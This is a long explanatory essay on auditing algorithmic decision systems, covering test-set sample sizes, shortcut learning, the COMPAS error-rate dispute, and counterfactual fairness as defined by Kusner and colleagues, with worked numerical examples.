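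A lender can also change the system after the test, by retraining the network, moving the approval threshold or letting loan officers overrule more of the scores. The lender's decisions may also affect whether borrowers default. If it charges people with low scores a higher interest rate, some of them will default because of the extra cost, which makes the low scores look more accurate than they were. Grote and colleagues call changes caused by a model's use "performativity".

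### How many cases are enough

Suppose the auditor satisfies the other conditions, tests the network on 300 independent cases and finds no errors. The true error rate may still be above zero. If it were 1%, the chance of 300 correct results in a row would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%. At a true error rate of 2%, the chance would be only 0.2%, but at 0.5% it would be 22%, so a perfect result would not be very surprising.

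Statisticians working at 95% confidence conventionally reject any error rate that would have produced a result this good less than 5% of the time. The highest rate they would not reject here is just under 1%. Dividing 3 by the number of error-free cases approximates this limit, so the auditor would need about 3,000 such cases to lower it to 0.1%. If the lender handles 50,000 applications a year, an error rate of 1% would mean 500 wrong decisions.

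The limit applies to the whole mix of applicants in the test. If only 15 of the 300 were self-employed, the same calculation allows an error rate of up to 18% for self-employed people. The cases also have to be independent. Three hundred applications from one broker in a single week may share peculiarities, so the auditor learns less from them than from 300 from different places and months.

Developers can spoil a test set by using it repeatedly. Suppose the lender's developers train 20 versions of the network, each with a true error rate of 5%, and try them all on the same 300 cases. Each version should make about 15 errors, but some will make fewer by chance. If the versions' errors are unrelated, the one with the fewest will typically make eight or nine. The developers might then choose that version and report an error rate of about 3%, although it is no better than the rest. Grote and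 colleagues say that test data must play no part in choosing the model, so developers can use a test set only once.

### Good scores for bad reasons

A model can pass a large, properly run test by relying on a pattern that will no longer hold once people act on its outputs. In 2015 Rich Caruana and colleagues described a model that predicted deaths from pneumonia and rated patients with asthma as less likely to die than other patients. The pattern in the hospital records was real, because doctors usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where the extra treatment saved many of them. If a hospital had used the predictions to decide who could go home, it would have denied these patients the treatment that had lowered their death rate.

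A test set from the same hospitals could not have revealed the danger, because the asthma patients in it had received the same care. The prediction was arguably correct as a forecast of who would die under the usual treatment. But a doctor deciding whether to admit someone needs to know what would happen without that treatment, which the test did not measure. Caruana's team preferred less accurate models that let a person see and correct how they handled asthma.

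In a related problem called shortcut learning, a model scores well by using an association that does not hold in other settings. Grote and colleagues give the example of a model that classifies diseases from annotations in the margins of medical images. It may do well on new images from the same source but fail at a hospital that annotates its images differently.

Recent experiments have raised similar doubts about AlphaFold 3. In *Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics*, Masters, Mahmoud and Lill (2025) studied how it and three similar models predict where a small molecule, such as a drug, attaches to a protein. On a standard benchmark, AlphaFold 3 places about 81% of molecules correctly, compared with 38% for the best earlier tool. The researchers then altered the protein pocket that holds the molecule. In one version, they replaced every building block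 touching the molecule with glycine, the smallest one, which removed most of the forces holding the molecule in place. In another, they filled the pocket with bulky building blocks, so the molecule should no longer have fitted.

They applied these changes to 285 pairs of proteins and molecules. In more than half of the cases AlphaFold 3 had originally got right, it still put the molecule in the same place. High confidence scores were a poor guide to accuracy. Among predictions scoring above 80, 42% to 52% still had the molecule in its original position, depending on the change, compared with 78% before any change.

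In *Adversarial Sequence Mutations in AlphaFold and ESMFold Reveal Nonphysical Structural Invariance*, Feldman, Brogi and Skolnick (2026) found that predictions for whole proteins could be just as insensitive. They replaced growing shares of the building blocks in 200 proteins with substitutes expected to do the most damage. With 40% replaced, AlphaFold 3 still predicted the same overall shape, on average, for single-chain proteins.

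Most of these altered proteins exist only on a computer, so the experiments mainly show that the predictions barely respond to changes that ought to matter. The strongest evidence of actual error comes from 15 proteins in the Feldman study. Laboratory work had already shown that mutations changed the shapes of these proteins, and AlphaFold 3 largely missed those changes too.

Feldman and colleagues point out that standard benchmarks are not designed to detect this problem. A biologist who wants the shape of a natural protein can still rely on AlphaFold's record, but that record gives little reason to trust its predictions about mutations. The study also casts some doubt on the checks Rathkopf describes. He cites tests by AlphaFold 3's developers in which the top-ranked shapes were better when there were more candidates. Feldman and colleagues found that choosing by confidence score identified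 the most accurate candidate at most 35% of the time. The two results are compatible, because a ranking can improve the average choice without often finding the best one. More worryingly, the average confidence score was still above the usual threshold for high confidence after the researchers replaced a fifth of each protein.

Knowing how a model works does not always reveal that its reasons are bad. Durán discusses a network that Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained in 2016 on more than 1,850 identity photographs to distinguish people who had been convicted or were wanted by police from everyone else. It achieved an AUC of 0.954. When Wu and Zhang retrained it on random labels, its accuracy fell to 48%, which suggests that the original network had found some real difference between the two sets of photographs. Durán argues that the result still gives nobody a reason to believe that a particular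 person is a criminal. What counts as a crime, and who gets convicted, depends on laws and social conditions that a face does not show. An auditor could explain a score completely by listing every facial measurement behind it without making the score any more credible.

### Testing a model like a drug

Medical researchers have long tested treatments that nobody fully understands by giving them to a randomly chosen group of patients and comparing the results with those of the other patients. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports such a trial with 105,934 women in Sweden. In the control group, two radiologists read each scan. In the other group, software decided whether a scan needed one radiologist or two and helped them spot suspicious areas.

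Screening with the software caught 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% in the control group, and the rate of false alarms was the same. The trial's main measure was the number of cancers found between screenings, which was 1.55 per 1,000 women with the software and 1.76 without it. That gap could easily be due to chance. The researchers wanted to show that the software would not raise this rate by more than 20%, and their results ruled out an increase of more than 18%.

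This trial is better evidence than a test score because it covered the radiologists as well as the software and followed what happened to the women afterwards. It did not require anyone to explain the network. But it tested only one system in one country, and the range of results in the mammography review is a good reason to repeat it elsewhere.

In *Can We Test AI Like We Test Drugs?*, Ratti and Zuchowski warn against taking the comparison with drugs too literally. Drugs and models can both work in ways that nobody understands, but that does not mean a method that works for drugs must also work for models. They think the comparison is more useful as a source of research strategies. One difference is that a tablet will contain the same molecule next year, while the lender may have retrained its network by then.

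People also disagree more about what counts as a good decision in some fields. Grote and colleagues object that computational reliabilism assumes settled standards for using a model's outputs, although people still dispute how far judges should rely on risk scores. Schmidt and Blatt (2026), in *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results*, argue that judging such a system's reliability requires considering its users and the ethical stakes. Who suffers the errors also matters, and an average does not show this.

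### Comparing approval rates

Suppose the lender's network approves 20% of Black applicants and 30% of white applicants. The impact ratio is the lower rate divided by the higher one, here 20 ÷ 30 = 0.67. Under the four-fifths rule, a common benchmark from US discrimination law, a ratio below 0.8 is a warning sign. Demographic parity requires predictions to be distributed alike across groups, which here would mean a ratio of 1.

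The ratio depends on which outcome the auditor counts. The same network refuses 80% of Black applicants and 70% of white applicants. The ratio of refusal rates is 70 ÷ 80, or 0.875, which looks much better than the ratio of approval rates, 20 ÷ 30, or about 0.67. Auditors normally use the favourable outcome, but they should say so and report each group's rate as well as the ratio.

The number of applicants also matters. If the network's long-run approval rates were the same for each group, chance would produce a gap this large about one time in ten with 100 people in each group, and less than one time in a million with 1,000 in each.

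An auditor can use a low ratio to decide where to look, but the ratio does not show what caused the gap. A ratio of 1 does not show that the lender treats people well, because, as Carey and Wu note, a decision-maker could choose carefully among the applicants in one group and at random in the other, and still achieve equal rates. The lender would grant loans to people in the second group who couldn't afford them, while refusing others who could. Tang, Zhang and Zhang (2023), in *What-is and How-to for Fairness in Machine Learning*, classify demographic parity as a measure of association and counterfactual fairness as a causal measure.

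### Why fair error rates can conflict

An auditor can also compare how often the model is wrong about people in each group. For a tool that flags defendants as likely to reoffend, precision is the share of flagged people who reoffend, the detection rate is the share of reoffenders it flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of non-reoffenders it flags. It seems reasonable to want all three to be equal across groups.

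Now suppose that 50% of group A and 20% of group B would reoffend (their base rates), and that the tool has 80% precision and 80% detection in both groups. For 1,000 people in each group, the numbers are:

| | Group A | Group B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Would reoffend | 500 | 200 |
| Reoffenders the tool flags (80%) | 400 | 160 |
| Everyone the tool flags | 500 | 200 |
| People it flags wrongly | 100 | 40 |
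| Would not reoffend | 500 | 800 |
| False-positive rate | 100 ÷ 500 = 20% | 40 ÷ 800 = 5% |

A person in group A who would not reoffend is four times as likely to be flagged as a similar person in group B. No programming error or prejudice is needed to produce this result, because it follows from the base rates once precision and detection are equal:

false-positive rate = detection rate × (1 − precision) ÷ precision × base rate ÷ (1 − base rate)

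The tool's developers could reduce group A's false-positive rate to 5%, but the precision or detection rate for that group would have to change. To keep the precision at 80%, the tool could flag only 125 people in group A, 25 of them wrongly. It would then identify 100 of the group's 500 reoffenders, and its detection rate would fall from 80% to 20%.

Carey and Wu summarise mathematical results showing that similar conflicts affect tools that produce risk scores. In general, a tool can satisfy all of these requirements only if the groups have the same base rate or its predictions are perfect.

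### The COMPAS dispute

This conflict lay behind the argument about COMPAS, a tool courts use to predict reoffending. In 2016 ProPublica compared the scores of defendants in Broward County, Florida, with their records over the following two years. It counted a medium or high score as a prediction that the person would reoffend. The tool wrongly flagged 44.9% of the Black defendants who did not reoffend, compared with 23.5% of the white defendants who did not. It also missed a larger share of the white defendants who did reoffend than of the Black defendants who did.

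Northpointe, the company that then sold COMPAS, replied that a score meant much the same for both groups. Of the defendants whom the tool flagged, 63% of Black defendants and 59% of white defendants went on to reoffend. Both sides' figures came from the same data:

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Base rate of reoffending | 51% | 39% |
| Flagged, among those who did not reoffend | 44.9% | 23.5% |
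| Not flagged, among those who did reoffend | 28.0% | 47.7% |
| Reoffended, among those flagged | 63% | 59% |

The different base rates account for much of the disagreement. If COMPAS had achieved its overall precision of 61% and its overall detection rate of about 63% in each group, the false-positive rates would still have been, by the formula above, about 42% for Black defendants and 26% for white defendants. The rest of the actual gap arises because COMPAS flagged a larger share of Black reoffenders than of white reoffenders.

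The calculation cannot determine which measure a court should care about most. A judge who reads a high score wants to know how likely this defendant is to reoffend, so precision matters. A defendant who would not reoffend has more reason to care about the false-positive rate, since a wrong flag may keep them in jail.

The base rates may also be inaccurate. The data record new criminal charges, and some offences never lead to a charge. If police watch Black neighbourhoods more closely, the records will exaggerate the difference in offending between the groups, and all the error rates calculated from them will be wrong too. An auditor can't detect this by comparing the scores with the same records.

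### What each level of access lets an auditor check

How many of these problems an auditor can find depends on what the lender hands over.

| Access | What the auditor can check | What remains uncertain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Black-box queries | Outputs for chosen applicants, the effect of changing an input variable, and approval rates for a set of test applicants | Rare failures, and whether the lender uses the same model for real decisions |
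| Parameters | Exact reproduction of a score, internal activity, and a more efficient search for changes that reverse a decision | Where the patterns came from and whether the labels were right |
| Training data | Missing groups, doubtful labels, proxies for race or sex, and test cases that also appear in the training set | What the finished model does with the data |
| Records | Model versions, thresholds, loan officers' overrides, earlier tests and later repayments | Anything the lender failed to record |

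Black-box access is enough for many tests, but the auditor also needs people with known outcomes to measure error rates, and their group membership to compare groups. Rare failures are harder to find. By the same arithmetic as before, ruling out a failure that affects one in a million random applications would take about three million queries with no failures.

An auditor who has the parameters can run the network privately, as often as necessary, and look for weaknesses without relying on random queries. This makes odd results easier to find but may not explain them. In the pneumonia case, queries could have shown that adding asthma to a patient's file lowered the predicted risk. To find out why, the auditor would have needed the hospital's treatment records as well as the training data.

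The auditor can also use records to judge whether to trust the lender's own test, by checking how many versions the developers tried on the test set and whether the people in it had passed an earlier credit check. For the refused applicant, the auditor also needs a copy of the version that scored her, because a retrained network can't show how the old one would have scored her with one fewer missed payment.

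## Testing whether race or sex changed a decision: counterfactual fairness

The lender's network approves 20% of Black applicants and 30% of white applicants, but those rates do not show whether race affected the decision to refuse one particular Black woman. The auditor would like to know how the network would have scored her had she been white, which nobody can observe. *Counterfactual Fairness* (Kusner, Loftus and colleagues, 2017) proposed a way to work this out from assumptions about what causes what. It defines a model as fair to a person if the model's output would have been the same had the person belonged to a different group, after accounting for how that change would have affected everything else about them.

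The paper defines fairness in terms of causes and does not study the insides of neural networks. Its test works the same way on a three-parameter formula as on a network with trillions of parameters. The paper matters here because it concerns what a decision depends on, including indirect dependence that a list of inputs does not reveal. If employers' prejudice lowers Black applicants' incomes, a lender that uses income to score applicants lets race affect the score, even if the application form has no question about race.

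### From a causal model to a counterfactual

A causal model consists of observed variables, background factors and equations. The observed variables might be race, income and missed payments. The background factors are unmeasured causes that the model does not explain, such as upbringing or luck. Each observed variable has an equation that calculates its value from its causes. Researchers usually draw an arrow from each cause to its effect, for example from race to income, and do not allow the arrows to form a loop.

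Kusner and colleagues calculate a counterfactual by a method they take from the computer scientist Judea Pearl:

1. Infer the person's background factors from the facts on record ("abduction").
2. Change the protected attribute and leave the background factors alone ("action").
3. Recompute every variable that the protected attribute affects, and then the model's output ("prediction").

The lender's original score, 0.5 + 0.5 × income − 0.2 × missed payments, makes the steps easy to follow. Let A be 1 for Black applicants and 0 for white applicants, and suppose that prejudice in hiring costs a Black applicant $20,000 a year. With income in units of $100,000, the equation could be:

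income = 0.5 − 0.2 × A + U

U stands for every other influence on income. The refused applicant earns $40,000, so her U is 0.4 − 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.1. Changing A to 0 and keeping U at 0.1 gives an income of 0.6, or $60,000. With the same two missed payments, she would have scored 0.5 + 0.3 − 0.4 = 0.4 instead of 0.3. Her race lowered her score, but the lender would have refused her either way.

A higher income might also have helped her to pay on time. Suppose the causal model gives a 60% chance that she would have missed one payment rather than two. With one missed payment, she would have scored 0.6 and got the loan. She would therefore have had a 60% chance of approval as a white applicant, compared with none as a Black applicant.

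Cases like this are why the definition compares probabilities. A model is counterfactually fair if, for every person and every possible output y:

P(Ŷ(A←a, U) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ(A←a′, U) = y | X = x, A = a)

Ŷ is the model's output, X is the person's other observed facts, a is their actual group and a′ is any other group. The arrow means "set to". The part after the vertical bar is the same on both sides because it describes the real person, whose record is the evidence about their background factors. The left side gives the person's chances as they are, and the right side their chances had A been a′. For the refused applicant, the chances of approval are 0 and 0.6, so the lender's rule fails the test.

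Because the equation must hold for each person, a favour to one applicant cannot offset harm to another. Kusner and colleagues point out that a rule about average effects would permit strong discrimination against half of the applicants as long as the other half benefited equally. Their definition does not require decisions to be accurate, so a lender that drew lots would satisfy it.

### The price of a red car

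Kusner and colleagues illustrate the definition with a car insurer that wants to predict accidents. Aggressive drivers have more accidents and also tend to prefer red cars. Members of one racial group prefer red cars too, but they do not drive more aggressively than anyone else or have more accidents. With invented numbers, a driver's preference for red cars is:

X = 2A + U

The variable A is 1 for members of the group and 0 for everyone else, and U measures aggressive driving. Suppose a driver's expected claims, in hundreds of dollars a year, equal U.

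An applicant has A = 1 and X = 3. The three steps give:

- background factor: U = 3 − 2 × 1 = 1
- changed attribute: A = 0
- recomputed preference: X = 2 × 0 + 1 = 1

If the insurer charges 0.5X, her price is 1.5, or $150. Outside the group, she would have paid 0.5, or $50. That difference makes the price unfair, even though the formula doesn't use A. If the insurer charges X − 2A instead, she pays 3 − 2 = 1 and would have paid 1 − 0 = 1 outside the group. Her price is $100 in both cases, so it is fair even though the formula uses race. It also matches her expected claims.

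An insurer could easily arrive at either formula by using least-squares regression, which finds the formula with the smallest average squared error. Suppose that half of its customers belong to the group, and that U has an average of 1 and a standard deviation of 1 both inside and outside the group. If the insurer supplies only X, the regression gives exactly 0.5X, and if it supplies both X and A, the regression gives X − 2A. Under 0.5X, members of the group pay $150 on average and everyone else pays $50, although both sets of drivers cost the insurer $100 on average.

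Kusner and colleagues prove that the same thing happens in any linear causal model with this structure. They conclude that omitting race "may introduce unfairness into an otherwise fair world". The insurer needs to know A to interpret X, because a taste for red cars is weaker evidence of aggressive driving in a group whose members like red cars anyway.

An insurer that holds no data on race cannot charge X − 2A, because it does not know A. A driver with X = 3 could have A = 1 and U = 1, or A = 0 and U = 3. Similarly, Boonen, Fan and Quan (2025) note in *Fairness-Aware Insurance Pricing* that many EU insurers do not collect data on gender, because EU law bans its use in pricing. To test such an insurer's prices for counterfactual fairness, an auditor would have to get the missing data from somewhere else.

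### Changing race and nothing else

A tempting shortcut is to change the race on an application, leave everything else alone and see whether the output changes. This flip test gives the wrong verdict on both of the insurer's prices:

| | Applicant | Counterfactual | Flip test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Group (A) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Preference for red cars (X) | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Aggressive driving (U) | 1 | 1 | 3 |
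| Price 0.5X | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Price X − 2A | 1 | 1 | 3 |

The unfair price passes the flip test because it stays at 1.5, while the fair price fails because it rises from 1 to 3. But the last column describes a far more aggressive driver, not the same woman in a different group. By the equation, anyone outside the group who likes red cars that much must have U = 3. Kusner and colleagues instead hold constant only what the protected attribute does not affect.

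A flip test can still show whether a model uses the recorded attribute directly. But a model that never receives the attribute always passes, whatever proxies it uses.

Several recent papers cite the 2017 definition but describe or run something closer to a flip test. Wang, Sambamoorthi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating fairness of machine learning prediction of prolonged wait times*, trained a model on 173,856 visits to an emergency department. In what they call a counterfactual analysis, they changed patients' sex, ethnicity or insurance status and kept everything else the same. The model missed 21% of long waits both before the changes and after each one. Language was also an input, so a Spanish-speaking Hispanic patient became a Spanish-speaking white patient. The result suggests that the model makes little direct use of ethnicity, but it doesn't show how much ethnicity affects the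 predictions through language or access to a family doctor.

Dong and Quan (2026), in *Efficient and Interpretable Transformer for Counterfactual Fairness*, define a fair insurance price as one that is equal for two policyholders who differ only in the sensitive attribute. Any formula that omits the attribute, including 0.5X, meets this definition. Yet Dong and Quan warn that removing sensitive information lets proxies take its place. Boonen and colleagues group policyholders who are similar on the other variables and compare the average premiums of men and women within each group. This again compares different people with similar records, so 0.5X could pass this test too.

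The survey *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (Wang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) contains the same misreading. Its example is a loan applicant whose race changes while "all other attributes remain constant". An auditor who reads that a model is "counterfactually fair" should therefore check what the researchers recomputed after they changed the attribute, because recomputing only the output is a flip test.

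Like a flip test, the full test requires only black-box access to the model. The auditor works out the counterfactual application, submits both versions and compares the outputs. The auditor also needs each applicant's race, enough data to estimate the equations, and a defensible causal model.

### What a fair model may use

A variable is a descendant of the protected attribute if a chain of arrows leads from the attribute to it. In the lender's causal model, income is a descendant of race, and so are missed payments if income affects them. Kusner and colleagues prove that a model is counterfactually fair if it uses only non-descendants. Their proof is that changing race doesn't change any non-descendant, so the model must give the same output. Background factors such as U are never descendants, because by definition nothing in the causal model affects them.

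A model that uses a descendant is fair only if the effect of the protected attribute cancels exactly, as it does in the price X − 2A. Adding race to the formula does not usually make the effect cancel. In another of the paper's examples, a city uses arrest records to decide where to send police. Housing is segregated, so race affects where people live. Police also make more arrests where they patrol more.

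The equation X = 2A + U can also describe policing, with X now measuring how heavily police patrol a person's neighbourhood. If the person's arrest risk is U + 0.5X, a regression that receives both X and A will reproduce this risk perfectly, as 1.5X − 2A. For a person with A = 1 and X = 3, it predicts 2.5. In the counterfactual, where A = 0, X falls to 1 and the prediction falls to 1.5. Including race made the insurance price fair because race had no effect on accidents. Here race affects arrests through policing, so an accurate forecast of arrests includes that effect.

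By the same reasoning, if prejudiced employers make Black borrowers more likely to default, then default is itself a descendant of race, and even a perfect forecast of who will repay is counterfactually unfair. Kusner and colleagues would have the lender predict only the part of the risk that race did not cause. They acknowledge that this may seem unfair to banks, which would bear the cost of other people's discrimination. They hope that fair lending can help more businesses owned by women, for example, to succeed, and that this may gradually weaken the discrimination itself, but they do not try to measure the effect.

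People may also disagree about which effects of a protected attribute are unfair. In the 1970s the University of California, Berkeley rejected a larger share of women than of men, largely because women applied more often to courses with high rejection rates. Someone who sees the choice of course as the applicant's own will not consider that effect unfair. For such cases the paper offers a path-dependent version of the definition. It changes the applicant's sex but keeps the chosen course fixed, so the change can affect the decision only through the chains of causes that people judge unfair.

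The rule about non-descendants also technically allows a model to use the race of a person's mother, because a mother's race is a cause of her child's race and not an effect of it. Kusner and colleagues answer that anyone who treats race as a protected attribute should also treat its causes as protected.

### Training a fair model

To build a fair model, developers need a causal model as well as training data. For each past borrower, software draws many sets of background factors that fit the borrower's record, drawing likelier values more often, and makes a copy of the record for each set. The developers then train an ordinary model on the enlarged data, but let it use only the background factors and any non-descendants of the protected attribute. For a new applicant, the software also draws sets of background factors and averages the model's outputs across them. It uses her income and race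 to infer these factors but does not enter them into the model directly.

Developers can do this with weaker or stronger assumptions, which the paper sorts into three levels:

| Level | What the developers assume | What the model uses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Which variables the protected attribute does not affect | Those variables only |
| 2 | Hidden factors that influence the observed variables, with some randomness | The likely values of the hidden factors |
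| 3 | Complete equations, such as an effect of the protected attribute plus a personal remainder | The personal remainders |

Level 1 is the safest, but race and sex affect so much of a person's life that Level 1 may leave developers with nothing to use. The stronger assumptions let developers extract more information from each record, but if those assumptions are wrong, some of that information may carry the effect of race back into the model.

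### The law-school study

Kusner and colleagues tried the method on survey data from 21,790 students at 163 US law schools. They predicted each student's first-year average grade from earlier grade-point average (GPA), score on the law-school entrance exam (LSAT), race and sex. They trained on 80% of the students and tested on the other 20%. They believed that race and sex affected both the GPA and the LSAT score, so they had no variables left for Level 1.

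For Level 2 they assumed a hidden factor called knowledge, which is independent of race and sex. Knowledge, race and sex influence the GPA, the LSAT score and the first-year grade. They inferred each student's likely knowledge and predicted the grade from that alone, in a model they called Fair K.

For Level 3, they predicted each student's GPA and LSAT score from race and sex, and kept the difference between the actual and predicted results. In an invented example, a woman of one race is predicted to score 33 on the LSAT and scores 37, while a woman of another race is predicted to score 37 and scores 41. Each scored 4 points above her prediction, so the model, Fair Add, treats their LSAT results as equally good. If two women from these groups had the same score, the model would treat their results differently.

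The study measured error by the root-mean-square error (RMSE), the square root of the average squared error:

| Model | What it uses | RMSE |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Full | GPA, LSAT, race and sex | 0.873 |
| Unaware | GPA and LSAT | 0.894 |
| Fair Add | Personal remainders of GPA and LSAT | 0.918 |
| Fair K | Inferred knowledge | 0.929 |

Fair Add's error is about 5% higher than the full model's, and Fair K's is about 6% higher. *Counterfactual Fairness* calls this a small sacrifice of accuracy, but none of the models predicts grades very well. *Learning for Counterfactual Fairness from Observational Data* (2023) repeated the comparison on 20,412 of the students, with a different split between training and test data. Guessing the same grade for everyone gave an error of 0.952. Using every variable lowered it to 0.896, while a model like Fair K lowered it to 0.932, a little over a third of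 that improvement.

Part of that loss in accuracy arguably doesn't mean the model is worse. In the causal model, race affects first-year grades, so a model that excludes this effect will match the recorded grades less closely even if it estimates the students' knowledge better. The RMSE can't distinguish this mismatch from ordinary errors.

To check for fairness, Kusner and colleagues assumed that their Level 2 causal model was true. They used it to generate data for students with their actual race and sex, and again with a different race or sex, then compared the predicted grades. Changing race shifted the full model's predictions and, to a lesser extent, the unaware model's. Changing sex had little effect on either model's predictions because the estimated effects of sex on GPA and LSAT scores were weak.

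If the causal model is right, the check shows that omitting race does not make a model fair. But the check provides no evidence that the causal model is right, which the experiment explicitly assumes. The 2023 paper also treats this causal model as true. Measured against it, omitting race removed about 85% of the gap between actual and counterfactual predictions, while the model like Fair K removed almost all of it.

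### Applications and extensions since 2025

An auditor who finds a model unfair may be unable to retrain it, perhaps because it belongs to another company. *Counterfactually Fair Regression via Optimal Transport* (Generali Lince, Gaucher and colleagues, 2026) adjusts the finished model's outputs instead. To adjust predicted grades, the method first estimates each student's ability, then ranks the predictions within each racial group at each level of ability. Suppose the two groups are equally large, and the 70th percentile at one level is 2.8 for Black students and 3.2 for white students. Students at that level and percentile in either group then receive a predicted grade of 3.0.

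On the law-school data, for Black and white students only, they compared this method with Fair K and with a method that enforces demographic parity:

| Method | Increase in error | Share of the original model's unfairness that remains |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fair K | 8.6% | 0.15% |
| Demographic parity | 5.2% | 8.8% |
| New method | 5.4% | 0.9% |

The new method is nearly as accurate as demographic parity and leaves about a tenth as much unfairness. These results depend on how the researchers estimated ability. When they used a neural network to estimate it, the new method left 20% of the original unfairness, while demographic parity increased unfairness to more than 16 times the original level.

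Repeated decisions are harder because each one can change the facts used in the next. Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *A Distribution Mapping Approach to Counterfactually Fair Reinforcement Learning*, studied 207 patients in a 12-week programme to reduce opioid misuse. Every week, a system that learned from earlier results relied on patients' own reports of pain to choose between a short automated call, a longer automated call and a call from a counsellor. Earlier research suggests that Hispanic Americans often report fewer pain conditions, possibly for cultural reasons, so the system could underestimate their need for a counsellor.

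The researchers' method carries a patient's rank over from one group to the other, week by week. A patient whose pain score is higher than 80% of comparable scores in one group gets the score that is higher than 80% in the other. They then estimated how many decisions would have changed with the protected attribute:

| Protected attribute | System uses the attribute | System omits it | New method |
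| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Education | 45% | 17% | 11% |
| Ethnicity | 46% | 17% | 10% |
| Age | 35% | 13% | 10% |
| Sex | 66% | 6% | 9% |

Omitting the attribute greatly reduced unfairness but still left one decision in six dependent on education or ethnicity. For sex, the new method did slightly worse than omission. Zhang and colleagues suggest that omission had already removed most of the unfairness, so errors in their estimates added more than the method removed. They used the same method to estimate the counterfactuals, so the percentages depend on the accuracy of those estimates. The study cannot show whether the extra fairness reduced the benefit to patients, because the measured benefit hardly differed between methods, even when the system chose calls at random.

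All these methods require someone to supply at least part of a causal model. In *FairPFN*, Robertson, Hollmann and colleagues (2025) tried to remove that requirement. They generated artificial data from about 1.5 million different causal mechanisms, and for each one produced outcomes both with and without the effect of a protected attribute. They then trained a neural network to take in the biased data and predict the outcomes without that effect. A user gives the network a new dataset and says which variable is protected.

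On the law-school data, changing a student's race always shifted the network's prediction by less than 0.05, on a scale from 0 to 1. On census data about income, the largest shift was just under 0.2. The network handles only one protected attribute, with two possible values, and assumes that nothing else in the data causes it. In the law-school test it reduced the influence of race, but its predictions were more closely related to sex than an ordinary model's. The researchers had to assume causal models for both datasets to calculate these results, so checking the network still requires a causal model, even if using it may not.

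Nobody knows the right causal model, so *Counterfactual Fairness with Graph Uncertainty* (Valério, Zerva and colleagues, 2026) audits decisions with many at once. An algorithm proposes sets of arrows that fit the data and respect whatever the auditor is sure of, for example that income cannot cause nationality. For each set, the researchers calculate everyone's counterfactual and count how many decisions change. The auditor can then report a range instead of a single figure. The algorithm has many possibilities to search, since even ten variables allow about 4.2 × 10¹⁸ arrangements of arrows.

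## How the verdict depends on the assumed causal model

Valério and colleagues give auditors a way to account for uncertainty about the arrows in a causal model. But even an auditor who knew every arrow and had unlimited data might be unable to tell whether a decision was counterfactually fair.

### Two worlds with the same data

Suppose a lender approves exactly those applicants whose manager at work gives them a good reference. Let X be 1 for a good reference and 0 for a bad one. The background factor U describes the manager and is equally likely to be 0 or 1 in each group of applicants.

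In an impartial world, managers with U = 1 praise everyone and managers with U = 0 praise nobody, so X = U. In a biased world, managers with U = 1 praise only their white staff and managers with U = 0 praise only their Black staff, so X equals U for white applicants and 1 − U for Black applicants.

| Applicant | Manager | Reference in the impartial world | Reference in the biased world |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
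| White | U = 1 | Good | Good |
| White | U = 0 | Bad | Bad |
| Black | U = 1 | Good | Bad |
| Black | U = 0 | Bad | Good |

In both worlds, half of each group gets a good reference and a loan. An experiment would not distinguish the two worlds either. If researchers randomly changed the names on staff records, so that managers took people to be Black or white, half of each group would still get good references.

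Yet the two worlds give opposite verdicts. In the impartial world, a Black applicant with a bad reference has a manager with U = 0, and the lender would also have refused her if she were white. In the biased world, her manager has U = 1, and she would have got the loan if she were white. Changing an applicant's race in the biased world reverses the decision for everyone.

An auditor could tell the worlds apart by collecting several references from each manager, which would reveal U. Kusner and colleagues allow for this by treating causal models as provisional and open to revision once someone measures a hidden variable. Often, though, the background factor concerns the applicant, such as how well she would have done at school if her teachers had seen her differently, and nobody can observe both outcomes. Kusner and colleagues concede in their 2017 paper that the equations in such a model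 are in general unfalsifiable, even with experiments on every variable, because infinitely many sets of equations fit the same results.

The verdict also depends on what the auditor's record of each applicant includes, because the definition compares a person's chances given that record. If the record left out the reference, a Black applicant in the biased world would have a 50% chance of a loan, the same as if she had been white, so the lender would pass the test. Kusner and colleagues describe a stricter version that would catch this case because it requires the outcome itself to stay the same, but they prefer the original.

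### The same arrow, four verdicts

The two worlds differ in whether race affects references at all, but the verdict can also depend on assumptions beyond which arrows the causal model contains. Silva, who co-wrote the 2017 paper, gives an example in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* (2024).

Suppose race affects scores on an admissions test. In this invented example, white applicants average 60 and Black applicants 50, and the scores in each group follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10. A college admits anyone who scores at least 10 points above their own group's average, which is about 16% of each group. A Black applicant scores 65 and gets in. Would she have got in if she had been white?

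The answer depends on how strongly the score each person would get as a Black applicant correlates with the score the same person would get as a white applicant. Nobody takes the test as both, so this correlation cannot be measured from any data.

| Assumed correlation | Her expected score had she been white | Her chance of admission had she been white |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 75 | 100% |
| 0.9 | 73.5 | 79% |
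| 0.5 | 67.5 | 39% |
| 0 | 60 | 16% |

Every row has the same arrow from race to score and predicts the same test results, but the college's rule is counterfactually fair only in the top row. *Canonical Representations of Markovian Structural Causal Models* (2025) makes the general point that the graph constrains the counterfactuals, and the equations determine whatever the graph leaves open.

Published methods fill this gap in different ways. The law-school model that used personal remainders gave each student the same remainder in the counterfactual as in reality, which implies a correlation of 1. Generali Lince and colleagues instead redraw part of the remainder, reasoning that an accident such as a distracting neighbour during homework need not happen again.

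Data can still narrow the possibilities. The lender's network approves 20% of Black applicants and 30% of white applicants. If we assume for now that nothing causes both race and the decision, then 30% of the Black applicants would have got a loan had they been white. Some of them may have got one anyway. The share who were refused but would have been approved if white is therefore at least 10%, if that 30% includes everyone who was approved, and at most 30%, if it includes none of them. Since the lender refused 80% of Black applicants, between 12.5% and 37.5% of those refused would have been approved had they been white.

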